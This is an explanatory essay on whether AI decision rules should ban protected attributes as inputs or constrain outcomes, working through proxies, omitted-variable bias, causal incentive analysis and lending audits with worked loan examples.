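# Banning Inputs or Constraining Outcomes: How to Specify What an AI May Weigh

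## Two ways to write the rule

An organisation that uses an AI system to make decisions about people often wants some information about them to play no part. For example, a lender that uses a statistical model to decide who gets a loan may not want an applicant's race to affect the decision. The lender could write, "The model must not receive or weigh the applicant's race," or it could write, "The model's approval rates for Black and white applicants must lie within two percentage points of each other." Race is the *protected attribute* in both rules, meaning the characteristic that must not affect the decision. The first rule is an *input ban*, which keeps the protected attribute away from the system or tells the system not to weigh it. The second is an *outcome constraint*, which applies to the decisions themselves.

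If race had nothing to do with income, address, schooling or anything else on the application form, a model without access to race would approve both groups at about the same rate, and the lender would satisfy both rules. If race is correlated with them, the lender can obey the ban and still approve one group far more often than the other. It can also meet the two-point limit by looking up each applicant's race and adjusting the score, which breaks the ban.

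### Banning the input

The simplest ban withholds the data. The lender removes race from the training data and doesn't ask for it on the application form. Researchers call this *fairness through unawareness* if the lender does nothing more. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018) examines a halfway version called "disparate learning processes", in which the developer uses race while training the model, typically to steer it away from patterns that track race, but the finished model never receives an applicant's race. This complies with the ban only if the ban covers the model's use but not its training.

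A lender can instead leave the information in the file and instruct the system not to weigh it. This makes sense only for a system that takes instructions in ordinary language, such as a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text). The lender gives the model the whole file, including the applicant's name, covering letter and bank statements, and adds a sentence telling it to disregard race. Whether the instruction works depends on *reliance*, which is how much the decision changes when someone changes one piece of information and holds the rest fixed.

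The most invasive kind of ban changes a language model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a file and producing an answer. Researchers can train a second, simple program to read an attribute such as race from those numbers. *Concept erasure* means editing the internal states so that a given method of this kind can no longer find the attribute, though a different method might.

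### Constraining the outcome

Outcome constraints differ in what they hold equal, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans, and 600 of the A applicants and 400 of the B applicants would repay.

A constraint on *decision rates* requires the lender to approve the same share of each group, such as 500 people from each of two equally large groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this statistical parity in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which means the people who receive a given decision have the same demographic make-up as the population they come from.

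A constraint on *error rates* compares the lender's mistakes across groups. Suppose that in both groups the lender wrongly refuses 10% of the people who would repay and wrongly approves 20% of the people who would default. It then approves 540 good and 80 bad risks in group A, 620 in all, and 360 good and 120 bad risks in group B, 480 in all. The error rates match exactly, but the approval rates are 62% and 48%, and 87% of the approved A applicants repay, against 75% of the approved B applicants. *The Fairness Field Guide*, a survey of fairness measures, explains that in general, when the groups' true repayment rates differ and the model makes mistakes, nobody can equalise both kinds of error rate and this repayment share across groups all at once. The survey uses the standard names for the three families of measure, which are independence (equal decision rates), separation (equal error rates)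 and sufficiency (decisions that mean the same thing in every group).

The remaining constraint looks at individuals. It requires *the same decision for paired cases*: two files that match in everything except race, or except race and the details that give race away, must get the same answer. Running the system on such pairs and comparing the decisions is a *paired test*. Dwork and colleagues proposed a more general version, in which people who are similar for the purpose at hand must get similar treatment. They write it as

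D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, and d(x, y) is a number from 0 to 1 measuring how much they differ in ways relevant to the loan. The system may decide partly at random, so M(x) is the set of chances it gives applicant x, such as a 70% chance of approval. D measures how far apart two such sets of chances are. If d(x, y) is 0.1, the two applicants' chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. If they differ only in race, and whoever sets the measure decides that race is irrelevant to lending, then d(x, y) is 0 and their chances must be identical, as under the paired rule. Within that limit, the lender may choose the system that loses it the least money.

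The rule depends on the similarity measure d, and Dwork and colleagues say that justifying such a measure is among the hardest parts of their proposal. They imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation publicly supplying it and leaving it open to revision. They also show that this individual rule by itself produces equal decision rates for two groups only when the groups are close under d, meaning that one group's spread of applicants could be turned into the other's without moving people far. When the groups differ substantially in relevant ways, treating similar people similarly leaves their approval rates unequal, and anyone who wants equal rates has to impose them separately.

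### Proxies and redundant encoding

All this is difficult because other information reveals race. A *proxy* is a permitted piece of information that reveals a protected attribute, alone or combined with others. The usual example is the ZIP code, the American postcode, which reveals a good deal about race where neighbourhoods are segregated.

People use the word "proxy" loosely, though, and Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, sorts out what they mean by it. "ZIP code is a proxy for race in lending" means that one can guess race from ZIP code in the data, while "the model uses ZIP code as a proxy for race" means that the model uses ZIP code as a substitute for race when it computes the score. Tschantz calls the first property *capacity* and treats it as a matter of degree that also depends on where one looks. A feature could correlate strongly with race across the United States,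 not at all in Georgia, and strongly in Atlanta. So many features have some capacity that an auditor who wants to find proxies will always find them, and Tschantz suggests prioritizing features with a lot of capacity or with other marks of proxy discrimination, such as actual use by the model. Several features that look innocent individually can also combine into a proxy that nobody would spot by reading the list of columns.

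*Redundant encoding* occurs when the lender has removed the attribute but the remaining data still contain it. Dwork and colleagues gave an early description of the problem under that name in an appendix to their paper, a "catalog of evils" that their framework should prevent. They were criticizing "fairness through blindness", their term for simply ignoring race or sex. For example, they argue that deleting the fields for a gay man's sex and the sex he is interested in from his Facebook profile almost surely does not hide his orientation, and they cite a somewhat informal study that predicted men's orientation from that of their male friends. Such an encoding can have an effect even if nobody knows it exists. They list redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because their residents are mostly poor or people of color, as the best-known case.

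The lending example is also realistic. The paper opens with a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* story about a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups, one of them named "White Picket Fences", by browsing, location and shopping habits. Capital One used the groups to choose which credit card to show a visitor first, and the authors worried that such sorting could steer minorities towards worse offers.

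Others saw the problem before Dwork and her co-authors. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, cite a 2008 paper by Pedreschi and others for the same objection to fairness through unawareness. They also give a way to measure the problem, which is to train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining data and score how well it ranks members of the group above non-members. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the remaining data reveal the attribute completely.

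A 2016 article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst spread the worry among lawyers. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, summarises the five ways they identified that a system can discriminate without anyone intending it: through proxies, the choice of what to predict, the labelling of past examples, the way those examples were collected, and the selection of features. Deleting a race column does not address the last four. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019), a set of lecture slides, explains that proxies are hard to remove because accurate decisions often require considering factors that correlate with the attribute. For example, a lender cannot discard income merely because it correlates with race.

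### Treatment and impact

Much of the technical literature borrows two terms from American law. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. An example is a loan officer who, because of race, quotes a Black applicant a higher interest rate than a white applicant with the same file. *Disparate impact* means unjustified unequal effects of a neutral rule, whatever anyone intended. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late and picks applicants accordingly. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, delays on the way will make them late more often. The company will then reject them more often, even though nobody considered their origin and they may be better at the job. The nearest terms in EU and UK law are direct and indirect discrimination,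 but this comparison doesn't cover the tests that courts apply.

Input bans correspond to disparate treatment and outcome constraints mostly to disparate impact, but the match is loose. A paired test examines decisions, but it checks whether race changed the answer for one person, which is a question of treatment. The two aims can also conflict. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* points out that a lender can always equalise its results by deliberately treating the groups differently.

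### Beyond race and sex

The same structure applies to attributes other than race, such as a pre-existing illness in health insurance, which Tschantz mentions. Dwork and colleagues discuss an advertiser who wants to find people with HIV, and their example shows that a rule's effect depends on how it defines the attribute. Suppose the rule requires that people with HIV see the advertisement exactly as often as everyone else. The advertiser can comply while showing it to many people who have AIDS and few who have HIV without AIDS, which leaves the sickest people in the group exposed to targeting.

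The attribute need not describe the person affected. Companies that build AI assistants publish documents on how their models should behave, and some of these name the company's own interests as something the model should not serve. In OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, a section headed "No other objectives" sets out the company's intention to "optimize model responses for user benefit and not revenue", as *Our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) explains. OpenAI lists this among commitments that go beyond "directly measurable model behavior" and concern what the company intends in training. The company has since reorganised the document around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar"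 to the old.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Anthropic's Claude models that by default, whatever the business deploying them instructs, they should never facilitate clearly illegal actions against users, including "illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics". This wording forbids an act and leaves the law to define it. The document also gives weight to some of Anthropic's own interests, describing help that creates "serious risks to Anthropic or the world" as undesirable. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* lists how Claude should take the company's interests into account as an open question.

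Proxies are a problem here too. If a rule tells an assistant to disregard which products its developer sells, the product descriptions may still identify them even after the brand names are removed from a comparison.

### What people want from each rule

People who favour a ban want a rule that is simple to state and treats each applicant as an individual. They think nobody's race should count for or against them. Askell and colleagues, writing about rules for AI models in general, say that clear rules make violations easier to identify and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, but often fail to anticipate every situation. Withholding a column is about as clear as a rule can get, since an inspector can check the data file. Defenders of the ban can also point out that equal acceptance rates protect groups but may do little for any one member. Dwork and colleagues describe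 a seller who accepts the right share of a minority but picks the wrong people from it, so that they do badly and the group gets a poor record.

People who favour a constraint care about what happens to applicants. If a lender refuses women twice as often as equally reliable men, a woman it refuses gains nothing from learning that her file didn't record her sex. A constraint also requires less trust, because an outsider can test the decisions without knowing how the lender reached them. Dwork and colleagues note that their measure can certify a system even when fairness depends on data the system never had. However, someone must still hold those data. To compare approval rates by race, the lender or its auditor must know every applicant's race, which a lender that applies the ban as strictly as possible will not have collected.

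## What mathematics shows about removing an attribute

When a lender deletes the group column, the other columns in the file determine how much of the difference between two groups goes away. Take again two groups of 1,000 loan applicants each, where 600 people in group A and 400 in group B would repay. A model that sees only an applicant's group gives everyone in A a score of 0.6 and everyone in B a score of 0.4, a gap of 0.20.

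Suppose applicants also report on the form whether they have a prepaid phone, and 200 people in group A and 800 in group B have one. Within each group, people with prepaid phones repay as often as the others, so a lender who already knows an applicant's group learns nothing more about repayment from the phone.

### The gap that remains

Now the lender deletes the group column and trains a model on the phone question alone. Of the 1,000 people with prepaid phones, 440 repay (120 from group A and 320 from group B). Of the 1,000 without one, 560 repay (480 from A and 80 from B). The most accurate scores available are therefore 0.44 for people with a prepaid phone and 0.56 for everyone else. Group A's average score is 0.2 × 0.44 + 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.536, and group B's is 0.464. The gap is 0.072, a little over a third of what it was.

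When a model omits a variable that matters to the outcome, a correlated feature takes on part of that variable's weight. Economists call this *omitted-variable bias*, and a short formula gives its size.

phone's weight without group = phone's own weight + (group's weight × how much the phone shifts the chance of being in A)

The phone's own weight is 0 and the group's weight is 0.20. Someone with a prepaid phone has a 20% chance of being in group A, compared with 80% for someone without one, so the shift is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The phone's weight becomes 0.20 × −0.6 = −0.12, which equals 0.44 − 0.56. Nobody at the lender had to intend this, and the training procedure includes no step for inferring anyone's group.

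Adding more such questions to the form widens the gap. With three questions, each with the same 20% and 80% split and unrelated to one another within a group, the gap rises to about 0.13, and with five it rises to about 0.16. As the number of questions grows, the answers together identify the group almost perfectly, and the gap approaches the original 0.20.

The ban also changes who gets low scores. The 200 members of group A with prepaid phones now score 0.44, although 60% of them repay. The 200 members of group B without prepaid phones score 0.56, although only 40% of them repay. People's scores now depend on whether they resemble the other group in a way that has nothing to do with repaying loans.

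Omitted-variable reasoning also lets auditors test for proxies by training the model without the attribute, then with it, and checking whether a feature's weight changes. Here the phone's weight goes from −0.12 to 0, so the phone was only a stand-in for group. Tschantz traces this idea back at least to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission and points out that the test can mislead when two features carry the same information. Ridge regression, a common method, splits the weight evenly between the two features when both are included and puts all of it on one when the other is left out. An auditor could then conclude that either feature is a proxy for the other, depending on which one they removed.

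### Training with the attribute, deciding without it

The formula suggests including the attribute as a remedy, even though that sounds backwards. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method of this sort for models that set prices or decide eligibility. The lender trains the model with group included, so that the model assigns group's effect to group itself. At decision time, the lender ignores the applicant's actual group and averages the scores the model would give the applicant as a member of each group. In the example, the trained model gives 0.6 to A, 0.4 to B and no weight to the phone, so everyone's average is 0.5 and the gap is zero.

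The method works better than dropping every suspicious question. Suppose that, within each group, prepaid users repaid five percentage points less often than others, and the 0.20 difference between otherwise similar members of A and B stayed the same. A model without the group column would give the phone a weight of −0.17, more than three times the true difference. The averaged model would give it −0.05, which leaves a gap of 0.03 that comes from the phone's own predictive value. Pope and Sydnor, who used data from a US system that profiles unemployed workers, report that their method eliminates proxy effects while keeping accuracy that a ban on the contentious variables would lose.

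In *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019) developed a similar method that they call *train-then-mask*. It trains the best model on all the inputs, sets the protected attribute to the same value for every applicant, and then adds to the scores the constant that makes the resulting decisions most accurate. In the loan example, the lender could treat everyone as a member of group B, which gives every applicant a score of 0.4, and then shift the scores.

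Ghili and colleagues built the method around two conditions. People who differ only in the protected attribute must get the same score. Within each group, the model must also rank people in the same order as the most accurate unrestricted model. The phone model violates the second condition, which they call *latent discrimination*, because it separates members of group A whom the full model ranks as equals. Their guarantee requires the other features to combine into a single ranking that holds for both groups, as in linear and logistic regression. If a longer job history predicted repayment in one group and default in the other, masking could not preserve both groups' rankings.

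They tested it on three standard data sets. The first records the incomes of 48,842 adults, and the second records the credit risk of 1,000 people in Germany. The third, known as COMPAS, records whether 3,537 African-American and 2,378 Caucasian people with criminal histories reoffended within two years. The table gives the difference between groups in the share of people whom a linear model put in the positive class, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

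| Data and protected attribute | All inputs | Attribute omitted | Train-then-mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, sex | 0.170 (82.5%) | 0.163 (82.4%) | 0.092 (82.3%) |
| German credit, age | 0.26 (75%) | 0.23 (73%) | 0.19 (74%) |
| COMPAS, race | 0.35 (76.8%) | 0.22 (76.5%) | 0.20 (76.6%) |

On the income data, omitting the attribute removed only 0.007 of the 0.170 gap. On COMPAS, it achieved most of the reduction that masking did. The damage from proxies therefore varies a lot between data sets, and a lender can't tell from the arithmetic of the loan example which kind of data set it has. Masking left a sizeable gap in every data set, presumably because the other features also differ between the groups and predict the outcome in their own right. The losses of accuracy were small, but on the income data a model that gives everyone the most common answer is already right 75.6% of the time.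 With neural networks, which don't satisfy the single-ranking condition, the method still reduced the gaps but no longer eliminated latent discrimination.

Averaging makes the scores less accurate if the 0.20 difference is real. The averaged model gives everyone in the loan example the overall average, 0.5, but 60% of group A and 40% of group B repay. A lender that sets interest rates from that score overcharges A for its risk and undercharges B. The average squared error of the scores is 0.240 for the model that sees the group, 0.2464 for the one that sees only the phone, and 0.25 for the averaged one. Ghili and colleagues accept that their method, like every other method aimed at proxies, loses calibration, the property that a given score means the same thing in every group.

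The difference could instead come from bad records. For example, loan officers may have written off late payments by group B as defaults and given group A more time. Then 0.5 for everyone may be closer to the truth than 0.6 and 0.4. The numbers in the file are identical in both cases, so the lender needs other evidence to tell them apart.

One argument for this approach over forcing equal rates is an invented example by Ghili and colleagues, in which eight people apply to a college. The college admits three of four applicants from the protected group and two of four from the other group. But it rejects one protected applicant and admits an unprotected one with the same test score and activities. The protected group therefore has the higher admission rate even though it is treated worse. Equalizing the rates would hurt that group again, whereas masking would increase its lead.

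Neither method complies with an input ban that covers training as well as use, because both require the lender to collect the attribute and train on it. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) list several possible reforms. One is a duty to use models that isolate the predictive power of the non-suspect variables, and another is a duty to collect and disclose data on who belongs to protected classes. It is hard to imagine the duty to use such models without something like the duty to collect data.

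### When withholding information works

The ban in the loan example failed because one permitted answer still indicated the group. Sometimes a diagram can show beforehand which answers will do this. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) represent a decision problem as a *causal influence diagram*, a set of points joined by arrows. One point is the decision, another is the objective, and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow from one fact to another means the first helps cause the second. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the system sees that fact before deciding.

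In their example, a university predicts applicants' future grades. Race influences which high school a student attended, the school influences the quality of the education, and the education influences the grade. The system receives the student's high school and gender but not race, so it already satisfies fairness through unawareness. They assume that gender has no effect on grades.

A *policy* is a rule for turning observations into decisions. A policy *responds* to race if, for at least one possible applicant, changing race and letting that change affect the variables downstream of it in the causal diagram would change the predicted grade. Race has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that a predictor must respond to race to be as accurate as possible.

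To check for a response incentive, one first deletes every arrow into the decision from a fact that could add no information about the objective beyond what the other observations provide. Here that removes the gender arrow and leaves the high-school arrow. One then looks for a path along the remaining arrows from race to the decision, and there is one through the high school. Everitt and colleagues prove that this test is as exact as a test based on the diagram alone can be. Some set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces a response incentive if and only if a path remains.

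A second theorem connects this result to fairness. A decision is *counterfactually fair* if, for a person with a given record and race, the chances of each decision would have been the same had that person's race been different, along with everything that race would have affected. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. In the grade prediction example, race has a response incentive and gender does not, so the most accurate predictions are unfair with respect to race. A careless designer could still build a predictor that treats men and women differently, since gender is one of its inputs, but this would not make it more accurate.

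Withholding the high school removes the only path from race to the prediction, so the response incentive disappears. A ban therefore works when it covers every useful observation that the attribute influences, but it can make predictions much less accurate. In this example, the university is left with only gender, which doesn't help predict grades, so its best policy is to predict the same grade for everyone.

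The fix is also easy to undo. While the system has the high school as an input, adding race would not make it more accurate. Once the school is removed, race would improve accuracy, and an optimal predictor that regained access to race would use it. Everitt and colleagues warn that in practice, unanticipated correlations between race and the remaining inputs can provide such access. The more useful information a ban removes, the more valuable any remaining proxy becomes.

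The same test applies to the loans. If belonging to group B makes people more likely to have prepaid phones, then deleting the group column leaves a path through the phone, and the lender must drop the phone question too. But suppose the group doesn't cause phone ownership, and both depend on where an applicant's family comes from. Changing only the group would then leave the phone unchanged, so there is no response incentive on group under the test, yet the gap of 0.072 remains. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) points out more generally that a prediction can be correlated with an attribute without any causal path from it. Anyone who adopts the causal test has to decide whether such a gap matters.

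### Predictions less equal than the labels

So far the blind model's predictions have shown a smaller gap than the data, but they can also show a larger one. To measure this, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, take the gap between groups in a model's average predictions and subtract the gap in its labels, the outcomes it was trained on. They call a positive result *introduced total variation*, meaning disparity that the model added.

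They describe a model that predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test. Its only input is whether an applicant studied maths or statistics. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. Among the men, 80% studied maths, compared with 20% of the women, so the real pass rates of men and women differ by 1.2 percentage points. If the model outputs probabilities, its average predictions for men and women differ by the same 1.2 points. If it must output yes or no and maximises the number of correct answers, it predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, and the gap between men's and women's predicted pass rates becomes 60 points.

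The same thing happens in the loan example. A lender that approves everyone with a score above 0.5 approves the people without prepaid phones, who make up 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The repayment gap is 0.20, but the approval gap is 0.60. With three questions like the one about prepaid phones, the approval gap rises to about 0.79.

The yes-or-no step caused the disparity here, but disparity can also appear in scores, even when the labels are equal. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, men and women are equally likely to pass the final test of a music course, and a model predicts the result from an initial test. Talented students pass the final 95% of the time and the others 5%. The initial test is biased, because all talented men pass it but only 90% of talented women do. Among untalented students, 5% of each sex pass it. Without gender as an input, the model can't account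 for a failed initial test being weaker evidence against a woman than against a man. On average, it gives men a predicted chance of passing the final that is 4 percentage points higher than women's, although both pass at the same rate.

Giving the model gender as an input removes that advantage. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this always works for a class of loss functions (the formulas that score a model's errors in training) called *P-admissible*. For these functions, the best possible prediction is the average outcome among people with the same inputs. Squared error and cross-entropy, a standard choice for predicting probabilities, both belong to the class. If the attribute is one of the inputs, the best prediction for each person is the average outcome among people in the same group whose other inputs match. Averaging these predictions over a whole group gives that group's average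 outcome, so the gap between groups in an optimal model's predictions equals the gap in the labels.

That guarantee covers only disparity added beyond what the labels already contain, so in the loan example, supplying the group returns the full gap of 0.20. It also fails for yes-or-no decisions. A lender that sees the group and approves every score above 0.5 approves all of group A and nobody in group B. Ashurst and colleagues note that one could preserve the result by accepting each person at random with a probability equal to their score, or by keeping to tasks that need no cut-off, such as setting an insurance payout.

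Individuals can also object. When the music model is given gender as an input, scores for women who failed the initial test rise from about 0.10 to 0.14. Scores for women who passed fall slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903, because the test is less accurate for women. A talented woman who passed might reasonably ask why her gender now counts against her.

Another example shows that a smaller overall gap can hide a new problem. Human reviewers give every CV five points, whether the degree is in maths or statistics, then unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model trained to imitate them on applicants with the same 80% and 20% split, but without seeing gender, gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, the same proportion as in the loan example. But the model now penalises all statisticians, including men, for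 their degree, which the reviewers never did. An auditor who had approved the degree as a legitimate criterion would miss this.

Ashurst and colleagues tested how often optimal models introduce disparity by generating random artificial problems, each with six variables, that met their graphical conditions. The optimal model introduced disparity above 0.01 in 20% of 1,000 problems under the yes-or-no loss, and in 16% of another 1,000 under a P-admissible loss. The effect therefore doesn't require carefully chosen numbers. But these rates are weak evidence about real lenders or employers, whose data don't come from random graphs.

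### What counts as using a proxy

A regulator might skip the question of incentives and ban the use of proxies directly, but it would then need to define "use". *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines it by what happens inside the program. A program uses a proxy if the result of some intermediate calculation is strongly associated with the protected attribute and changing that result changes the program's output.

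They motivate this definition with examples of banks that see only an applicant's ZIP code and interest in a loan. The first bank refuses everyone from the two mostly black ZIP codes, which is clearly proxy use. The second accepts applicants from one mostly white and one mostly black ZIP code and refuses those from another of each. It could have inferred race from the same data but didn't, so the definition does not count this as proxy use. The third accepts applicants with high interest from the mostly white ZIP codes and applicants with low interest, who are less likely to take up the offer, from the mostly black ones. Race and approval are then uncorrelated, so the bank passes any test of equal approval rates even though its first step sorts people by race. The definition counts this as proxy use because the result of checking whether a ZIP code is mostly black predicts race and changes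 the decision.

Under this definition, the association must run both ways. In Tschantz's gym example, the proxy is the locker room, which a program can compute from a person's locker number. Although the number reveals the person's sex, it isn't a proxy, because sex doesn't reveal the number. Without the two-way requirement, almost any rich set of inputs would count as a proxy, because together they usually predict the attribute.

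Both conditions come in degrees. For the strength of association Datta and colleagues use a measure from information theory,

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

where X is the result of the intermediate calculation, Z is the attribute, H(X|Z) is the uncertainty left about X once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. It is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 for perfect proxies. Influence is the chance that the output changes when one swaps in the intermediate result of another, randomly chosen person. In the lender's yes-or-no rule, the phone's association with group is 0.16 and its influence is 0.5. With three questions, the calculation "did at least two answers point to group A?" has an association of 0.35. An inspector who checked the questions one at a time would find only the weaker links.

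An inspector needs access to the program's workings for this. Datta and colleagues list four conditions that a sensible definition should meet:

- A model that lets the attribute itself affect its output counts as using it.
- Replacing an input with a calculation that reconstructs it from the other inputs doesn't change the verdict.
- Adding an input that the model ignores doesn't change the verdict either.
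- A model whose inputs are independent of the attribute is cleared.

They prove that no definition based only on which outputs go with which inputs can satisfy all four, because a reconstructed proxy can cancel out and have no effect on the input-output behaviour. Their detection method, which handles decision trees and regression models among others, assumes a cooperative operator and some data that records people's protected attributes. A human must still judge whether each use it finds is acceptable. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson adapt the definition to models that predict a number and give algorithms for finding the proxies.

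Kilbertus and colleagues define the matter by what would happen in the world. Someone first decides which variables count as proxies. A model is then free of proxy discrimination if forcing the proxy to any value, and letting the effects spread, leaves the distribution of its predictions unchanged. Suppose P is a numerical rating of an applicant's neighbourhood, and X is a credit-history score that depends partly on race A and partly on the neighbourhood, so that X = aA + bP + noise. The lender's score is uP + vX. If one forces P to a value p, the score becomes

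(u + vb)p + v(aA + noise)

The neighbourhood stops affecting the score only if u = −vb, which makes the score v(X − bP). A lender that deletes the neighbourhood sets u to 0, but the neighbourhood still affects the score through credit history. To cancel that influence, the lender has to keep P as an input and subtract bP from X. Kilbertus and colleagues prove separately that deletion is enough when the proxy affects none of the remaining inputs.

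Only the neighbourhood's contribution has been removed from the score. The term aA remains, so race still affects the score through credit history. An ordinary regression of credit history on neighbourhood also gives the wrong value for b, the causal effect of neighbourhood on credit history, because race influences both.

Someone stricter could object to every causal path from the attribute except those that run through an accepted reason. The standard case is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. If one accepts choice of department as a fair reason, only the remaining influence of sex is a problem. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a model generally needs sex as an input to remove that remaining influence while keeping the accepted part. They also prove that one generally cannot tell from data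 on people's attributes, features, outcomes and predictions whether such unjustified influence exists. They do this by constructing two causal scenarios with identical statistics, one with the influence and one without.

The two definitions sometimes disagree. Tschantz imagines a model that adds a proxy to another feature, in a population where the proxy lowers that feature by the same amount. Changing only the proxy changes the model's output, so the proxy has influence in Datta's sense. In the population the two effects cancel, so the model passes Kilbertus's test. Tschantz also doubts the assumption in Kilbertus's framework that an attribute must cause its proxy. His example is an employer who uses willingness to gather shopping carts to find workers with low healthcare costs. That willingness is plainly a proxy for low costs, but neither causes the other, since both come from good health.

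On Tschantz's reading, Prince and Schwarcz instead count using a feature as proxy discrimination when the feature helps the firm because of its link to the protected attribute. The prepaid phone fits this definition because it loses all its predictive value once the group is known. This may be the easiest definition to apply for a regulator who can obtain group data, because it requires neither the program's code nor a full causal diagram. However, it has the same weakness as omitted-variable tests when several features carry the same information.

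### How far the theorems reach

The incentive theorems describe optimal policies, but real models are not optimal. A model trained on too little data, or too simple to represent the best policy, may respond to a feature that doesn't improve its performance, as language models sometimes do with uninformative proxies. Even for optimal policies, the absence of an incentive guarantees only that *some* optimal policy ignores the attribute, and another policy with the same accuracy might use it. Ashurst and colleagues add that a diagram alone can rule out an incentive, but confirming one requires the data. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so a path that adds 0.001 to accuracy looks the same as one that adds 0.1.

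Someone also has to draw the diagram correctly, which is easier for the parts the designer controls, such as which columns the model receives, than for the causes of a credit history. In the loan example, the result of the test depends on whether group influences phone ownership or merely shares a cause with it, and the lender can't tell which from its file.

Everitt and colleagues also analyse only a single decision with a fixed set of observations. One can treat a series of decisions this way by settling in advance how the system will make the later ones, but that is awkward for an agent that chooses what to look up before deciding. If the agent can open an applicant's social media page or search for a former employer, the arrows into the final decision depend on its own earlier choices, and deleting the high school from the application form does not stop the agent from finding it elsewhere.

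## Records from lending, medicine, insurance and hiring

The invented lender's file recorded everyone's group and repayment, so it was easy to calculate what remained after a column was deleted. Real records often lack one or the other. A mortgage file may include the applicant's race but not whether the borrower defaulted, while American lenders who make personal loans know who defaulted but are not allowed to ask about race. Researchers have to fill in the missing information, and how they do it affects what their results mean.

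### Simulated prices for real mortgage applicants

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) used mortgage applications from the Boston area in 1990. The data included race, age and marital status, along with details about applicants' finances, jobs and properties that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had collected from lenders to supplement the usual records. The data did not show who defaulted, so Gillis simulated defaults. She fitted a model to the lenders' approval decisions, using about fifty characteristics but not race or ethnicity, then rescaled it until the default rate among approved applicants matched a published figure. This gave each applicant a probability of default, and a random draw determined whether they defaulted.

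A hypothetical lender then trained a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants without using race. When the lender applied the model to 2,000 other applicants, the median predicted risk was higher for minority applicants than for white applicants. Gillis repeated the exercise without the ten variables that correlated most strongly with race, and the gap between the medians shrank but did not close. She attributes part of the shrinkage to the lender having fewer variables to distinguish applicants, which pushes all the predictions towards the middle. She shows the gaps in graphs but does not give figures for them.

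She also measured how well the other variables predict an attribute, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.84 for whether an applicant was above the area's median age and 0.90 for marital status. For race, she concluded that the loan variables identify Black borrowers more accurately than ZIP code areas do. But the printed scores are 0.79 for the loan variables and 0.86 for the ZIP code areas, so either someone swapped the numbers or the conclusion is wrong. Both scores are well above guessing, so race can be partly inferred from either source, but I would not rely on the claim that ordinary loan variables predict it better.

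The simulated defaults are a bigger weakness. The model that generated them left race out, so race does not help predict default once the other variables are known, and the lender's model could not become more accurate by reconstructing it. The gap that remains after race is deleted comes from differences in variables such as debt and credit history. The simulation therefore shows that deleting race does not equalise predicted risk, but it does not show that software rediscovers race and uses it.

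The defaults may also contain old discrimination, because they derive from lenders' decisions in 1990. If some of those lenders refused Black applicants because of their race, a model of their decisions that left out race would shift part of that effect onto correlated variables, just as the phone question took on part of the group's weight.

The narrowest version of the ban is still easy to enforce on software because, as Gillis points out, a company can guarantee that an algorithm never receives the race column. A loan officer who meets an applicant, however, sees their race, and it is very hard to show afterwards that race played no part in the decision.

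A stricter ban would list the permitted inputs instead of the forbidden ones. When Gillis limited the lender to a few traditional inputs, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, its predictions became less accurate. Such a list could also shut out people traditional lenders already overlook. She cites 2010 figures showing that 11% of American adults had no credit record and another 8.3% had one that a commercial scoring model could not use. For some of these people, rent and utility payments may be the best available evidence that they pay on time.

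### An audit of 79,251 loans

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses records from a US online platform that approves and prices personal loans with no human involvement, using a model that excludes race and gender. The main data set covers 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with the monthly repayments and every input to the platform's model. The records did not include borrowers' race, which the platform estimated from surname and location. It estimated gender from first name.

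The researchers compared profits between groups because default rates can mislead. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's default risk perfectly and lends to anyone whose risk is below 10%. If one group has more members just under the limit, that group will default more often even though the lender treated everyone alike. But if the lender also prices each loan according to its risk, loans to different groups should earn about the same.

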